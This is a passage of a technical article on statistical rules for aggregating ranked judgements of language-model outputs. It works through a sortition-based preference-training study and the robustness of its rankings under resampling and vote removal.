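More lists would not correct the last three figures. Making clean training pairs by keeping only the best and worst answers exaggerates the gap between F and D, because F can beat D only by finishing first and lose to D only by finishing last.

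Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, warn that keeping every pair implied by a partial list can give inconsistent estimates. They describe a rule for choosing pairs that avoids this problem, which they credit to Azari Soufiani and colleagues. The rule finds each answer that splits the list cleanly, meaning that the judge has placed every other answer either above or below it. It then compares that answer with every answer below it and gives those comparisons equal weight. The weight can differ between splitting answers, which affects precision but not consistency.

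In a complete list, every answer divides the others into those above it and those below it, so keeping all the pairs is safe. If the judge names the best three of five in order, the rule keeps 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 pairs, which are all the pairs the list implies. If the judge only sorts the five into two good answers and three bad ones, the list implies six pairs, but none is safe to use. The team then has to use the full likelihood, summing over the possible orders as it can for ties. That sum is easy to compute with five variants but can become very slow for long lists, which is why analysts break partial lists into pairs.

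The rule depends on Plackett-Luce's asymmetric noise. For models with symmetric noise, such as normally distributed noise, *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) recommends keeping all pairs from complete lists and weighting them equally.

### How much accuracy breaking costs

Zhu and colleagues compare the two fits on complete lists, assuming that Plackett-Luce generated the lists and that the reward is linear in known features. Both fits converge to the true parameters, but the full fit is asymptotically more efficient, meaning its estimates vary less once there are many lists.

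The pairwise fit is only slightly less precise than the full fit for a typical comparison of variants. If all the variants are equally strong, the variance formulas imply that the pairwise fit needs about 4% more lists to reach the same precision with three variants, 9% more with five and 15% more with ten. Treating the pairs as independent is a bigger problem, because it makes the standard errors about 30% too small with five equally strong variants. The section on certainty discusses this.

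Lee and colleagues study whether longer lists help an algorithm that chooses which answers the judge ranks. They also assume Plackett-Luce and a linear reward. Their measure is the suboptimality gap, the average difference in true reward between the best answer and the one that the learned reward would select. With d features, T rounds and Sₜ answers ranked in round t, the main term of their upper bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

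(d / T) × √(1/S₁ + 1/S₂ + … + 1/S_T).

If every list has K answers, this equals d / √(KT), so the bound falls as lists get longer, whereas earlier bounds for ranking feedback stayed the same or got worse. Lee and colleagues also prove that the gap cannot in general shrink faster than d / (K√T), which is smaller than their upper bound by a factor of √K.

The bound's main term depends on KT, the total number of answers the judge reads, so it is the same for 100 lists of ten answers as for 500 pairs. The bound doesn't measure the work of ranking each list. Going by the bound alone, long lists save effort only if ranking ten answers is easier than judging five pairs. That may be true for a model judge, but Zhu and colleagues cite advice that people should rank no more than seven options.

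The main term is also the same for the full loss and rank-breaking if K is small relative to d. In a simulation with 100 possible answers per prompt, the gap shrank under both losses as K rose from 2 to 10. With K = 5, the gap after 200 rounds was about 0.04 with the full loss and 0.02 with rank-breaking, even though Plackett-Luce had generated the rankings. This doesn't contradict the efficiency theorem, because both versions used fast approximate updates instead of an exact fit. The full-loss version also had to approximate an average over possible rankings when choosing which answers to show, and Lee and colleagues attribute its worse result to this.

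They then used prompts and answers from two real data sets, and longer lists helped again. They ran only the rank-breaking version, so the experiment doesn't compare the two losses. A reward model supplied the rankings, so the experiment also doesn't show how either loss handles real human disagreement.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared the two losses on three simulated robot tasks, using a model's rankings of three, four or five images. Neither loss was consistently better. Plackett-Luce was competitive with or better than the alternatives for at least one list length in each task, but picking the best of three lengths after seeing the results favours it.

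### When Plackett-Luce is false

Efficiency compares how quickly two methods approach the same number. If the judge's lists don't follow a Plackett-Luce model, the full fit and the pairwise fit generally approach different numbers, and collecting more lists makes each more precise without closing the gap. On complete lists, the pairwise fit approaches the strengths that reproduce each variant's average win rate. The full fit approaches the strengths that give the judge's lists the highest average log-probability under Plackett-Luce.

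The split example shows how far apart the answers can be. Here are three fits that would all be consistent if Plackett-Luce were true:

| Fit | Order |
|---|---|
| Full Plackett-Luce likelihood | Y, X, Z |
| All pairs | X, Y, Z |
| The best answer against each of the others | X, Z, Y |

Y ranks first, second or last depending on the fit. In the third fit, Y never wins a comparison, so its estimated strength has no lower limit.

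If Plackett-Luce were true, the three orders would agree given enough lists, so a team with complete lists can compute all three as a quick check on the model. If they still disagree with plenty of data, the team has to decide which quantity it wants. A variant's average win rate has a clear meaning whether or not any statistical model is true, while Plackett-Luce strengths are hard to interpret once the model fails. The full fit's small gain in efficiency is a poor reason to switch from win rates to strengths.

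## Five trained models scored by six rules

In February 2026, Sana, Wu and Wells scored five variants (four trained models and the untrained original) with six rules. Four are Borda, Copeland, Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce. The other two, Kemeny and Mallows, find one ranking that is close to all the lists. All six rules put the variants in the same order. Several of the rules had to produce that order, and arithmetic on the published tables shows which ones.

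### The variants and their training data

Sana and colleagues wanted to know whether a more representative group of raters produces a model that better reflects the public's values. They used DPO to train the base (not instruction-trained) version of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open-weight model with eight billion parameters, on preferences from the PRISM data set. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues introduced PRISM in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers, up to four at a time, on a scale from 1 to 100. Sana and colleagues turned these ratings into pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

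| Variant | Training data | Raters | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | One panel, drawn by lottery to fit US demographic quotas | 145 | 5,737 |
| US-Rep | PRISM's own sample of US raters, matched to the census | 230 | 9,541 |
| Soft Panel | All raters, weighted by their chance of selection in the same lottery | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| Full PRISM | All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| Base | None | – | – |

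The lottery is a form of sortition, the random selection that organisers use to fill citizens' assemblies. It draws only panels that meet quotas on seven attributes, and it gives the person least likely to be chosen the highest possible chance. The quotas don't cover country of residence, so only 56 of the 145 raters on the Hard Panel came from PRISM's US group. Another 27 came from the UK, and most of the rest came from other countries.

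Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel's training loss equals the Hard Panel's loss averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw. Both variants therefore target the same demographic mix, the Hard Panel through a single draw and the Soft Panel through weights.

Each trained variant received 3,538 updates, or about two passes over the full set of pairs. With the same number of updates on smaller data sets, training used each Hard Panel pair about 20 times and each US-Rep pair about 12 times. The variants therefore differ both in whose preferences training used and in how often it repeated each one.

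### The constitution and the judge

The judge ranked answers by how well they followed a "constitution", a list of 75 rules for how an AI system should behave. Huang, Liao and colleagues had collected the rules for *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) from 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

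This constitution also came from a voting rule. Huang and colleagues used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups, multiplied the groups' estimated rates of agreement with each statement, and kept the statements with the highest products. Agreement of 80% in both groups gives 0.64, while 100% in one and 60% in the other gives 0.60, so the product favours statements that both groups accept. A variant that scores well against the constitution follows principles with broad support, but its score may be a poor measure of how it handles questions that divide the public.

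GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, wrote 40 questions for each rule, or 3,000 in all. Every variant answered every question. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question five times, seeing them in a new random order each time. This produced 15,000 complete lists.

The team checked the judge for two known biases, position and length. An answer was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, depending on where it appeared in the prompt. With no position bias, this would be 20%. Shuffling the answers spreads this effect across the variants. The longer answer won 53.7% of pairwise comparisons, which Sana and colleagues call a mild preference that doesn't explain the main ranking. That is reasonable for the larger gaps between variants, but Soft Panel beats Full PRISM in only 52.0% of lists, so a difference in length could matter there. The length statistics pool all five variants, so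 they don't show whether Soft Panel's answers tended to be longer.

The judge was fairly consistent when it ranked the same five answers again. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently, averaged 0.776. Two rankings therefore disagreed on about 1.1 of the ten pairs on average.

### Kemeny and Mallows

The Kemeny ranking is the order with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the lists. Equivalently, as Phung and Hamel (2025) note in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation problem*, it has the most pairwise agreements. To find it, we sum N(x, y) over every pair in which a candidate order places x above y, do this for each candidate order, and pick the one with the highest sum.

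In the duplicate example, the order B, A, C agrees with the lists on 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 of 15 pairs, and A, B, C on 10. Kemeny therefore puts B first, as Copeland does. B is the Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet winner comes first in every Kemeny ranking, a general result that Kawashima and Sukegawa (2026) set out in *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties*. When the majorities form a cycle, Kemeny uses their sizes. In the earlier cycle of P, Q and R, the order P, Q, R has 21 agreements and no other order has more than 17, so Kemeny chooses it and overrides only the narrowest majority, R's 6–5 win over P.

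Finding a Kemeny ranking can take too long when there are many candidates, even with only four lists. Five variants have only 120 possible orders, so a computer can try them all.

The Mallows model treats each list as a noisy copy of one central ranking. *Partition-Mallows Model and Its Inference for Rank Aggregation* (2021) gives the probability of a list that disagrees with the central ranking on d pairs as proportional to e^(−φd). A larger φ means the lists stay closer to the central ranking. The log-likelihood is −φ times the total number of disagreements, minus a term that doesn't depend on the central ranking. So for any positive φ, the central ranking that maximizes the likelihood is the one with the fewest disagreements, which is the Kemeny ranking.

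Sana and colleagues estimate φ at 0.219, so each extra disagreement makes a list about 20% less likely. The formula then implies that a list disagrees with the central ranking on about 4.1 of the ten pairs on average. A random order would disagree on 5. (Some authors write the model with φ^d instead. A φ of 0.219 would then mean only about one disagreement per list, which the published win rates rule out.)

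The judge usually gives a similar ranking when it sees the same answers again (1.1 disagreements, compared with 4.1 between different questions), so most of the variation comes from the questions. Hard Panel is ahead overall, but on many individual questions another variant is consistently better.

The team also tested the Mallows model on lists left out of the fit and reported a log-likelihood of −14,107.4. That figure is consistent with a test set of about 3,000 lists, where giving every order the same probability would score about −14,362. If the test set was that size, the model gives a typical held-out list only about 9% more probability than it would have if every order were equally likely.

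### The published scores

| Variant | Borda average | "Copeland" | Bradley-Terry | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 2.459 | 13,762 | 0.384 | 0.375 |
| US-Rep | 2.118 | 3,542 | 0.102 | 0.113 |
| Soft Panel | 2.006 | 167 | 0.017 | 0.071 |
| Full PRISM | 1.930 | −2,113 | −0.070 | 0.026 |
| Base | 1.488 | −15,358 | −0.432 | −0.584 |

Kemeny and Mallows rank the models in the same order as these four columns, with Hard Panel first, followed by US-Rep, Soft Panel, Full PRISM and Base. The paper's abstract cites the six methods as evidence that Hard Panel consistently ranks first.

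### Counting the confirmations

The first two columns contain the same information. The "Copeland" scores are net wins, which can be calculated from the Borda average when the lists are complete. Hard Panel's Borda average of 2.459 gives 15,000 × (2 × 2.459 − 4) = 13,770, compared with a published score of 13,762. The same formula gives 3,540, 180, −2,100 and −15,360 for the other four models. Rounding the Borda averages to three decimals can shift these results by up to 15, which is enough to explain every difference from the table. The paper's "Copeland win rate" is the Borda average divided by 4.

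The Bradley-Terry scores come from slightly different data. Sana and colleagues fitted them to 30,000 pairwise preferences, although the 15,000 lists of five contain 150,000 pairs. The fit almost certainly used one majority verdict per pair of models on each question, because ten pairs on 3,000 questions make exactly 30,000 verdicts and the team computed a majority winner for each question.

Since every pair has the same number of verdicts, the Bradley-Terry order must match the order of total wins among them. That order could in principle differ from the Borda order over all the lists, but it was unlikely to, because the five rankings of each question mostly agree. The published strengths show how little the majority step changed:

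| Variant | Average win rate, all lists | Average win rate implied by Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 61.5% | 61.6% |
| US-Rep | 53.0% | 53.1% |
| Soft Panel | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Full PRISM | 48.2% | 47.8% |
| Base | 37.2% | 36.9% |

If the five rankings had been independent, each with a 61.5% chance of favouring Hard Panel, taking their majority vote would have raised its win rate to about 71%.

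Halpern and colleagues point out that taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting Bradley-Terry produces the Copeland order. Here each majority vote covers a single question, so the fit follows the sum of each variant's Copeland scores over the 3,000 questions. The Bradley-Terry column is therefore closer to a Copeland count than the Copeland column is.

Kemeny and Mallows also count as one result, because the Mallows fit always returns the Kemeny ranking. So the six rules reduce to three calculations: the average win rate, the Kemeny ranking and the Plackett-Luce fit. They use the same lists, so a flaw in the questions or in GPT-5.2's preferences would affect all three.

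The agreement between Borda and Kemeny is still informative because the two rules can disagree, as they do in the duplicate example. It also implies some majority results that the paper's text doesn't report. In a Kemeny ranking, each variant must beat or tie the one directly below it, since otherwise swapping the two would reduce the number of disagreements with the ranked lists. US-Rep therefore beats or ties Soft Panel, and Full PRISM beats or ties Base.

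Hard Panel is very probably the Condorcet winner, though confirming this would take a majority count over all the lists. Sana and colleagues report that it beats US-Rep in 57.6% of lists and Full PRISM in 61.8%. Its Borda average of 2.459 is the sum of its four win rates, so its rates against Soft Panel and Base must add up to 1.265. It could lose to one of them only if it beat the other in more than 76.5% of lists. Bradley-Terry predicts that it beats Soft Panel in 59% of lists and Base in 69%, and the model's predictions for the reported pairs are accurate to within a percentage point.

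If the remaining majorities also follow the published order, the Copeland scores are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Those scores would confirm that the majorities contain no cycle, but they would also make Soft Panel's 52–48 lead over Full PRISM look as large as the lead between any other two adjacent models.

### Where Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce differ

The two sets of strengths give the same order but different distances.

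| Gap | Bradley-Terry | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel to US-Rep | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| US-Rep to Soft Panel | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Soft Panel to Full PRISM | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Full PRISM to Base | 0.36 | 0.61 |

The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce columns differ partly because Bradley-Terry used the majority verdicts, while Plackett-Luce used all 15,000 lists. On complete lists, Borda averages determine the Bradley-Terry strengths, so a reader can calculate the result of fitting Bradley-Terry to all 150,000 pairs. With that fit, the gap from Soft Panel to Full PRISM falls from 0.09 to 0.06, which accounts for more than half of the difference between the two columns. The gap from Full PRISM to Base stays at about 0.36, so the difference there comes from the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models themselves.

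Both sets of strengths predict how often one variant beats another, and the paper reports enough win rates to check some of the predictions.

| Quantity | Observed | Bradley-Terry | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel beats Full PRISM | 61.8% | 61.2% | 58.6% |
| Hard Panel beats US-Rep | 57.6% | 57.0% | 56.5% |
| Soft Panel beats Full PRISM | 52.0% | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Full PRISM, average win rate | 48.2% | 47.8% | 50.7% |
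| Base, average win rate | 37.2% | 36.9% | 32.6% |

Only the first three rows test Bradley-Terry, and it does well on them. It is accurate on the last two because the fit reproduces win totals by design. Plackett-Luce is less accurate on all five rows. It puts Base nearly five points too low and predicts that Full PRISM wins more than half its comparisons, when it actually wins fewer than half.

The likely reason is that Plackett-Luce weights last places heavily. Among nearly equal variants, dropping from fourth to fifth lowers a variant's strength four times as much as dropping from first to second. A variant that alternates between high and low places therefore gets a lower strength than a steady one with the same average place, as when Y overtakes X in the split example.

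Base appears to be more erratic than Plackett-Luce predicts. The published intervals come from resampling whole lists, so their widths reflect how much each variant's points vary from list to list. The standard deviation for Base is about 1.6 points, but it would be about 1.4 if Plackett-Luce were correct. For the trained variants, it is between 1.2 and 1.4.

The predicted last-place rates support the same conclusion. Under Plackett-Luce, strengths matching the observed win rates would put Base last in about 35% of lists, while the published strengths put it last in about 41%. The fit probably lowered Base's strength because Base came last in more than 35% of lists. If so, Base must have placed higher in the other lists than the model predicts, because its average rank is fixed. The number of lists in which each variant came last would settle this, but the score tables don't include it.

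An untrained model could easily behave like this. Sana and colleagues warn that such models can be less fluent in conversation, and they added stopping rules to keep the variants from writing further turns of dialogue. If Base sometimes rambles but otherwise answers about as well as its rivals, its last places reflect how often it fails rather than the quality of its usual answers. A reader who takes the Plackett-Luce gap of 0.61 as the typical benefit of training would then overestimate that benefit.

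### Smaller models

The team repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2 models of one and three billion parameters, and all six rules again gave the same order.

| Measure | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel minus US-Rep, Borda | 0.157 | 0.242 | 0.341 |
| US-Rep minus Soft Panel, Borda | 0.291 | 0.269 | 0.112 |
| Soft Panel minus Full PRISM, Borda | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| Full PRISM minus Base, Bradley-Terry | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
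| Full PRISM minus Base, Plackett-Luce | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Base's average win rate, observed | 44.5% | 43.4% | 37.2% |
| Base's average win rate, Plackett-Luce | 41.3% | 40.7% | 32.6% |

Plackett-Luce underestimates Base at every size, so the result at 8B is unlikely to be chance. For the smallest model, the choice of rule changes the conclusion about ordinary preference training. Under Bradley-Terry, training on all the raters hardly helped: the strengths imply that Full PRISM beats Base 51% of the time, compared with 56% under Plackett-Luce.

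At both 1B and 3B, the gap between Soft Panel and Full PRISM is slightly larger under Plackett-Luce (0.03) than under the published Bradley-Terry scores (0.02), so the compressed gap seen at 8B does not recur. This supports the view that much of the difference at 8B came from using majority verdicts.

Sana and colleagues conclude that the advantage of panels grows with model size. Two of the Borda gaps do grow, the one between Soft Panel and Full PRISM and the one between Hard Panel and US-Rep. Their summary measure, the mean score of the two panel variants minus the mean score of US-Rep and Full PRISM, also rises from about 0.10 to 0.14 to 0.21. But this measure counts US-Rep as a baseline, although its raters were also chosen to represent the US and it beats Soft Panel at every size. The trend is also based on three models, and the largest comes from a different Llama release than the other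 two.

### Matched updates

Training on the smaller data sets changed the model more. The parameters of Hard Panel and US-Rep moved about 15% to 24% further from their starting values than those of Full PRISM and Soft Panel. The team therefore retrained them with fewer updates (2,200 for Hard Panel and 2,100 for US-Rep), which brought all four variants to nearly the same distance.

The order stayed the same under every rule. Hard Panel's Borda lead over US-Rep fell from 0.341 to 0.315, and Soft Panel's lead over Full PRISM fell from 0.076 to 0.066. Soft Panel's lead shrank even though the team had retrained neither it nor Full PRISM. Borda scores depend on the other answers in each list, and new answers from two other variants required a new round of judging, so a lead can shift by 0.01 without any change in the models being compared.

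This experiment makes it unlikely that Hard Panel leads merely because its parameters moved further. The repetition of pairs remains a possible cause, since even the shorter run used each Hard Panel pair about 12 times.

Representativeness alone probably doesn't explain most of Hard Panel's lead either. Soft Panel uses weights from the same lottery, yet Hard Panel beats it by 0.453 Borda points, six times Soft Panel's lead over Full PRISM. The particular 145 raters drawn, the repetition of their preferences and luck in a single training run could all contribute to the gap. Soft Panel and Full PRISM are the study's cleanest comparison because they share the same pairs and number of updates, and the benefit there is much smaller. But Soft Panel also corrects for some raters supplying more pairs than others, a step that the description of Full PRISM doesn't mention.

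### The limits the team acknowledges

Sana and colleagues list their reliance on one family of models and on an automated judge as limitations. They also applied US population targets to raters from many countries, and took some targets, such as religion, from surveys because the census doesn't cover them. They describe using raters from outside the US as a compromise that let them fill the quotas. Few other data sets record raters' demographics, which makes the method hard to repeat elsewhere.

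*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a later version of the study, adds a second preference data set and describes the benefit of sortition as "dataset-dependent". Hard Panel still gives the strongest result on PRISM, but Soft Panel is more competitive when selecting a small panel means throwing away much higher-quality data.

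## How certain the order is

If Sana and colleagues repeated the five-variant study, the order might change. How likely that is depends on whether they wrote new questions, asked the judge to rank the same answers again, scored the lists with another rule, or trained the models again. A confidence interval covers only the kinds of variation included in its calculation, and the published intervals cover new questions and new judgements at most.

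### The bootstrap

The bootstrap uses existing data to estimate how much a score would vary in new data. A program draws n lists at random with replacement from the original n, so some lists appear several times and others not at all. It recomputes the score from this resample and repeats this, typically 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the recomputed scores form a 95% interval.

In the split example, Borda ranks X first in 59% of resamples and Z first in 25%, and all three variants tie in the rest. Twenty lists are therefore too few to separate X from Z. Plackett-Luce puts Y first, alone or in a tie, in 69% of the same resamples.

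With 2,000 lists in the same proportions, X would win nearly every bootstrap resample under Borda, and Y would win nearly every one under Plackett-Luce, so either result would look certain on its own. Because a bootstrap keeps the rule fixed, it doesn't measure how much the order depends on the rule, however many lists are collected.

### Five rankings of one question

The bootstrap also treats the lists it draws as independent, but the study's 15,000 lists are not, because the judge ranked the same five answers to each of 3,000 questions five times. If the judge prefers Hard Panel's answer to a question in one ranking, it will probably do so in the others.

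Hard Panel ranks above Full PRISM in 61.8% of the lists. If the lists were independent, the standard error would be √(0.618 × 0.382 / 15,000) = 0.0040, and the 95% interval would be about 0.016 wide. Sana and colleagues resampled whole questions, keeping each question's five rankings together, and got an interval for this win rate of 0.602 to 0.634, which is twice as wide. The 15,000 lists therefore measure the win rate about as precisely as 3,500 independent lists would.

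According to the paper's appendix, all its intervals come from resampling single rankings, which contradicts the main text. The interval's width supports the main text, since resampling single rankings would have made it half as wide.

The intervals in the study's tables of Borda scores and net wins are too narrow because they come from resampling single lists. Resampling single pairwise results would make them narrower still. With five equally good variants, a variant's points in a list are equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives a variance of 2. If the four pairwise results were independent coin flips, the variance would be 1. Treating the pairs as independent therefore makes the standard error too small by a factor of √2, or about 30%. For m variants the factor is √((m + 1)/3), which grows with the length of the list.

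The table shows how the unit affects the interval for Hard Panel's average win rate of 61.5%. The middle row is the published interval, and the other two are estimates.

| Unit | Number of units | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise result | 60,000 | 0.008 |
| List | 15,000 | 0.011 |
| Question | 3,000 | about 0.022 |

The resampling unit also explains why Plackett-Luce looks more than twice as precise as Bradley-Terry for Hard Panel, whose published strength has an interval 0.036 wide under Plackett-Luce and 0.082 wide under Bradley-Terry. The Plackett-Luce interval comes from resampling all 15,000 lists. The Bradley-Terry fit used one majority verdict per pair on each question, and its interval matches the width that resampling the 3,000 questions would give.

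The wider intervals matter most for close pairs. Soft Panel beats Full PRISM in 52.0% of lists, with a question-level interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. Full PRISM would overtake it in roughly one resample in 400, so new questions and repeated judgements are unlikely to reverse this result at 8B. A reversal would abruptly change both models' Copeland scores.

The order is less certain for the smallest model size, 1B, where the full Kemeny order reappeared in 94% of resamples of single lists. If one close pair caused nearly all the failures, doubling the standard error would lower that figure to about 78%.

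When two variants' scores come from the same lists, it is better to report an interval for the gap between them, found by resampling the questions and recomputing the gap each time. Readers often check whether the variants' separate intervals overlap, but this is a poor test in that case.

### More readings or more questions

The widths of the published intervals also indicate how often the judge's two readings of a question disagree. The rate is about 9% for Hard Panel against Full PRISM and about 24% for Soft Panel against Full PRISM. The higher rate makes sense because Soft Panel and Full PRISM are the closest in quality.

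Repeated readings average out only the judge's inconsistency. Five readings instead of one narrowed the interval by about 8% for Hard Panel against Full PRISM, and by about 22% for Soft Panel against Full PRISM. Using the same 15,000 judgements on 15,000 different questions would have made both intervals about 0.016 wide, instead of 0.032 and 0.028. A team that can easily write more questions should therefore collect one ranking for most of them, and repeated rankings for a few hundred to measure how consistent the judge is.

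For the repeated readings, Sana and colleagues ran the judge, GPT-5.2, at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely output, and shuffled the answers before each reading. The differences between readings therefore mostly reflect how sensitive the judge is to the order of the answers. They don't show how another judge would rank the answers, and a preference that GPT-5.2 applies every time doesn't widen the interval.

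Even the 3,000 questions may not be independent, because GPT-5.2 wrote 40 for each of the 75 rules in the constitution. If, for example, results for two questions on the same rule had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error for a random sample of rules would be √(1 + 39 × 0.05) ≈ 1.7 times as large. Soft Panel's interval against Full PRISM would then run from about 49.6% to 54.4%, which includes 50%.

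Whether to make this correction depends on what the team wants to claim. If it only wants to know how well the variants follow these 75 rules, it should keep all 75 and resample the questions within each. If it is using the rules to represent a wider set of public values, it should resample whole rules.

### Training the models again

Each variant at each size came from one main training run, and Hard Panel's data came from one panel of 145 raters. The study's intervals don't measure how much the results would vary with a different random seed or panel. Sana and colleagues note that averaging over several panels could reduce the variance, but they trained on one to follow the practice of citizens' assemblies.

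This matters a great deal for the claim that drawing raters by lottery produces better models, but not for a team choosing which of five finished models to release. Asking more questions would measure these models more precisely but would provide no information about the next model trained the same way.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the order wasn't due to lucky seeds. The four trained variants ranked in the same order at 1B, 3B and 8B, and each size needed new training runs. If the order at each size were random, all three would match with a probability of 1 in 576. But the study describes only one panel. If those 145 raters happened to give unusually useful preferences, that alone could put Hard Panel first at every size. The shorter retraining of Hard Panel at 8B has the same limitation.

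The direct test is to train each recipe several times, with new seeds and, for Hard Panel, new panels. Each training run then counts as one observation. If two recipes are equally good and each is trained three times, the chance that all three runs of a given recipe outrank all three of the other is 1 in 20. With four runs each, it is 1 in 70. A few repeats can therefore be informative, although each one requires a full training run.

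### Changing the rule

The broadest test of how much the rule matters is a mathematics study in which Hariri and colleagues ranked 20 models with 72 methods. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well each ranking matched the ranking by average accuracy.

With all 80 attempts at each question, the mean tau was between 0.93 and 0.95 on each of the four benchmarks. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so a typical method ordered only four to six pairs differently from accuracy. Depending on the benchmark, 19 to 34 methods matched the accuracy order exactly.

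The lowest agreement on each of the four benchmarks was between 0.68 and 0.79. Minimax, which judges each model by its worst head-to-head result, had the lowest agreement on two benchmarks. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with low Borda scores, had the lowest on a third. A model that also estimates the difficulty of each question and the chance of guessing the answer had the lowest on the fourth.

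Borda, Copeland and Bradley-Terry had a tau of at least 0.85 on all four benchmarks. Plain Bradley-Terry matched accuracy exactly on one, and Borda and Copeland on none. The paper also reports each method's average agreement with all the others. On AIME'24, this was 0.94 for Bradley-Terry, 0.92 for Borda and 0.91 for Copeland. On BrUMO'25, it was about 0.94 for all three.

Some of this agreement is mathematically necessary. Davidson's version of Bradley-Terry, which allows for ties, gave the same order as accuracy on every benchmark. When two models attempt the same questions, one model's wins minus losses against the other depend only on the difference in their accuracy, so a method that ranks by wins plus half-ties must reproduce the accuracy order.

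With 80 attempts per question, Borda and Copeland are no longer guaranteed to rank the models in the same order as accuracy, because the study treats each question as one voter that ranks the models by how often they solved it. With one attempt per question, both must give the same order as accuracy, so their tie for best method in the study's single-attempt test is not evidence in their favour.

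Plain Bradley-Terry ignores ties, which can change the order of the models. Hariri and colleagues give an example in which model D solves six of eight questions, E solves five and F solves two. Counting only the questions that exactly one model in a pair solves, D beats E 3–2, D beats F 6–2 and E beats F 3–0. Bradley-Terry ranks E slightly ahead of D, mainly because E never loses to F. Duplicating the eight questions any number of times would not change this order.

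Chance made more difference than the choice of rule. With one attempt at each question, even the best methods produced orders with a tau of only 0.78 to 0.86 against the order by accuracy over 80 attempts, which means about 13 to 21 pairs of models were in the wrong order. Using only each model's most likely answer was even less reliable. On HMMT'25, the hardest benchmark, this gave a tau of 0.64, compared with an average of 0.79 for one randomly sampled attempt. Sana and colleagues also judged only the most likely answer from each variant, so their order might change if the variants sampled their answers, as chatbots usually do.

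These results apply only partly to comparisons of preference-trained variants. The 20 models differed widely in ability, with average accuracy on HMMT'25 ranging from 8% to 55%, so most pairs were easy to order. Plackett-Luce and plain Bradley-Terry also gave the same order, because each attempt only separates the models that were right from those that were wrong, and on such data the Plackett-Luce likelihood depends only on pairwise wins. The results therefore don't show what Plackett-Luce gains or loses by using whole lists.

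### Removing a handful of votes

A ranking can also depend heavily on a few judgements. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes whose removal would change the top model in a Bradley-Terry ranking. (This is a different team from the one that collected the constitution.)

The method uses calculus to approximate how much removing each vote would change the gap between two models' scores, because testing every possible set of votes would take far too long. It removes the votes that most support the current order, then recalculates the scores to check whether the order changes. Every reported change is therefore real, but the search may miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the order, especially when several votes matter only in combination.

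| Data | Judge | Votes | Removed to change the top model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

The Chatbot Arena votes come from an older public release, in which two preview versions of GPT-4 held the top two places. In both influential votes, one of these versions lost to a much weaker model. Such losses have a large effect on the scores because Bradley-Terry gives them a low probability. GPT-5.1 predicted that most users would have preferred the GPT-4 answer in both cases.

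Removing a few votes can change the leader mainly because the top scores are very close. With all the votes included, it took two removals. It took 38 after Huang and colleagues deleted every vote involving the second-placed model, and 63 after they deleted every vote involving the models in second to fifth place.

They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully written questions. Expert judges can't be the whole explanation, because MT-bench is also far more robust than Chatbot Arena when a language model judges both. MT-bench compares only six models, while the Chatbot Arena data cover 64, so the top models in MT-bench may be further apart.

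A ranking can be reliable even if removing a small percentage of the votes would change it. In n independent votes between two equal models, wins minus losses has a standard deviation of √n, so a lead of about 2√n is just statistically significant. Removing that many of the leader's wins erases the lead. This takes 2% of 10,000 votes but only 0.2% of a million, although the evidence is equally strong. Removing two votes erased the lead between the two GPT-4 previews, so that lead was far below this threshold and the models were effectively tied.

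Removing votes at random is much less disruptive. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes, the top model on Chatbot Arena stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other data set, the top model stayed first in every trial.

The order in the five-variant study is much harder to overturn by removing lists. Hard Panel's Borda lead over US-Rep is 0.341 points per list, or about 5,115 points in total. Removing one list can reduce the lead by at most four points, so changing the winner would require removing at least 1,279 lists, or 8.5% of the data. Reversing the order of Soft Panel and Full PRISM would require removing at least 285 lists, or 1.9%.

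In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extend the method to adding and reversing votes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, they changed which model ranked first by removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine. On WebDev Arena they needed 179 removals, ten times as many as Huang and colleagues needed. Both teams' counts are therefore upper limits on the minimum needed.

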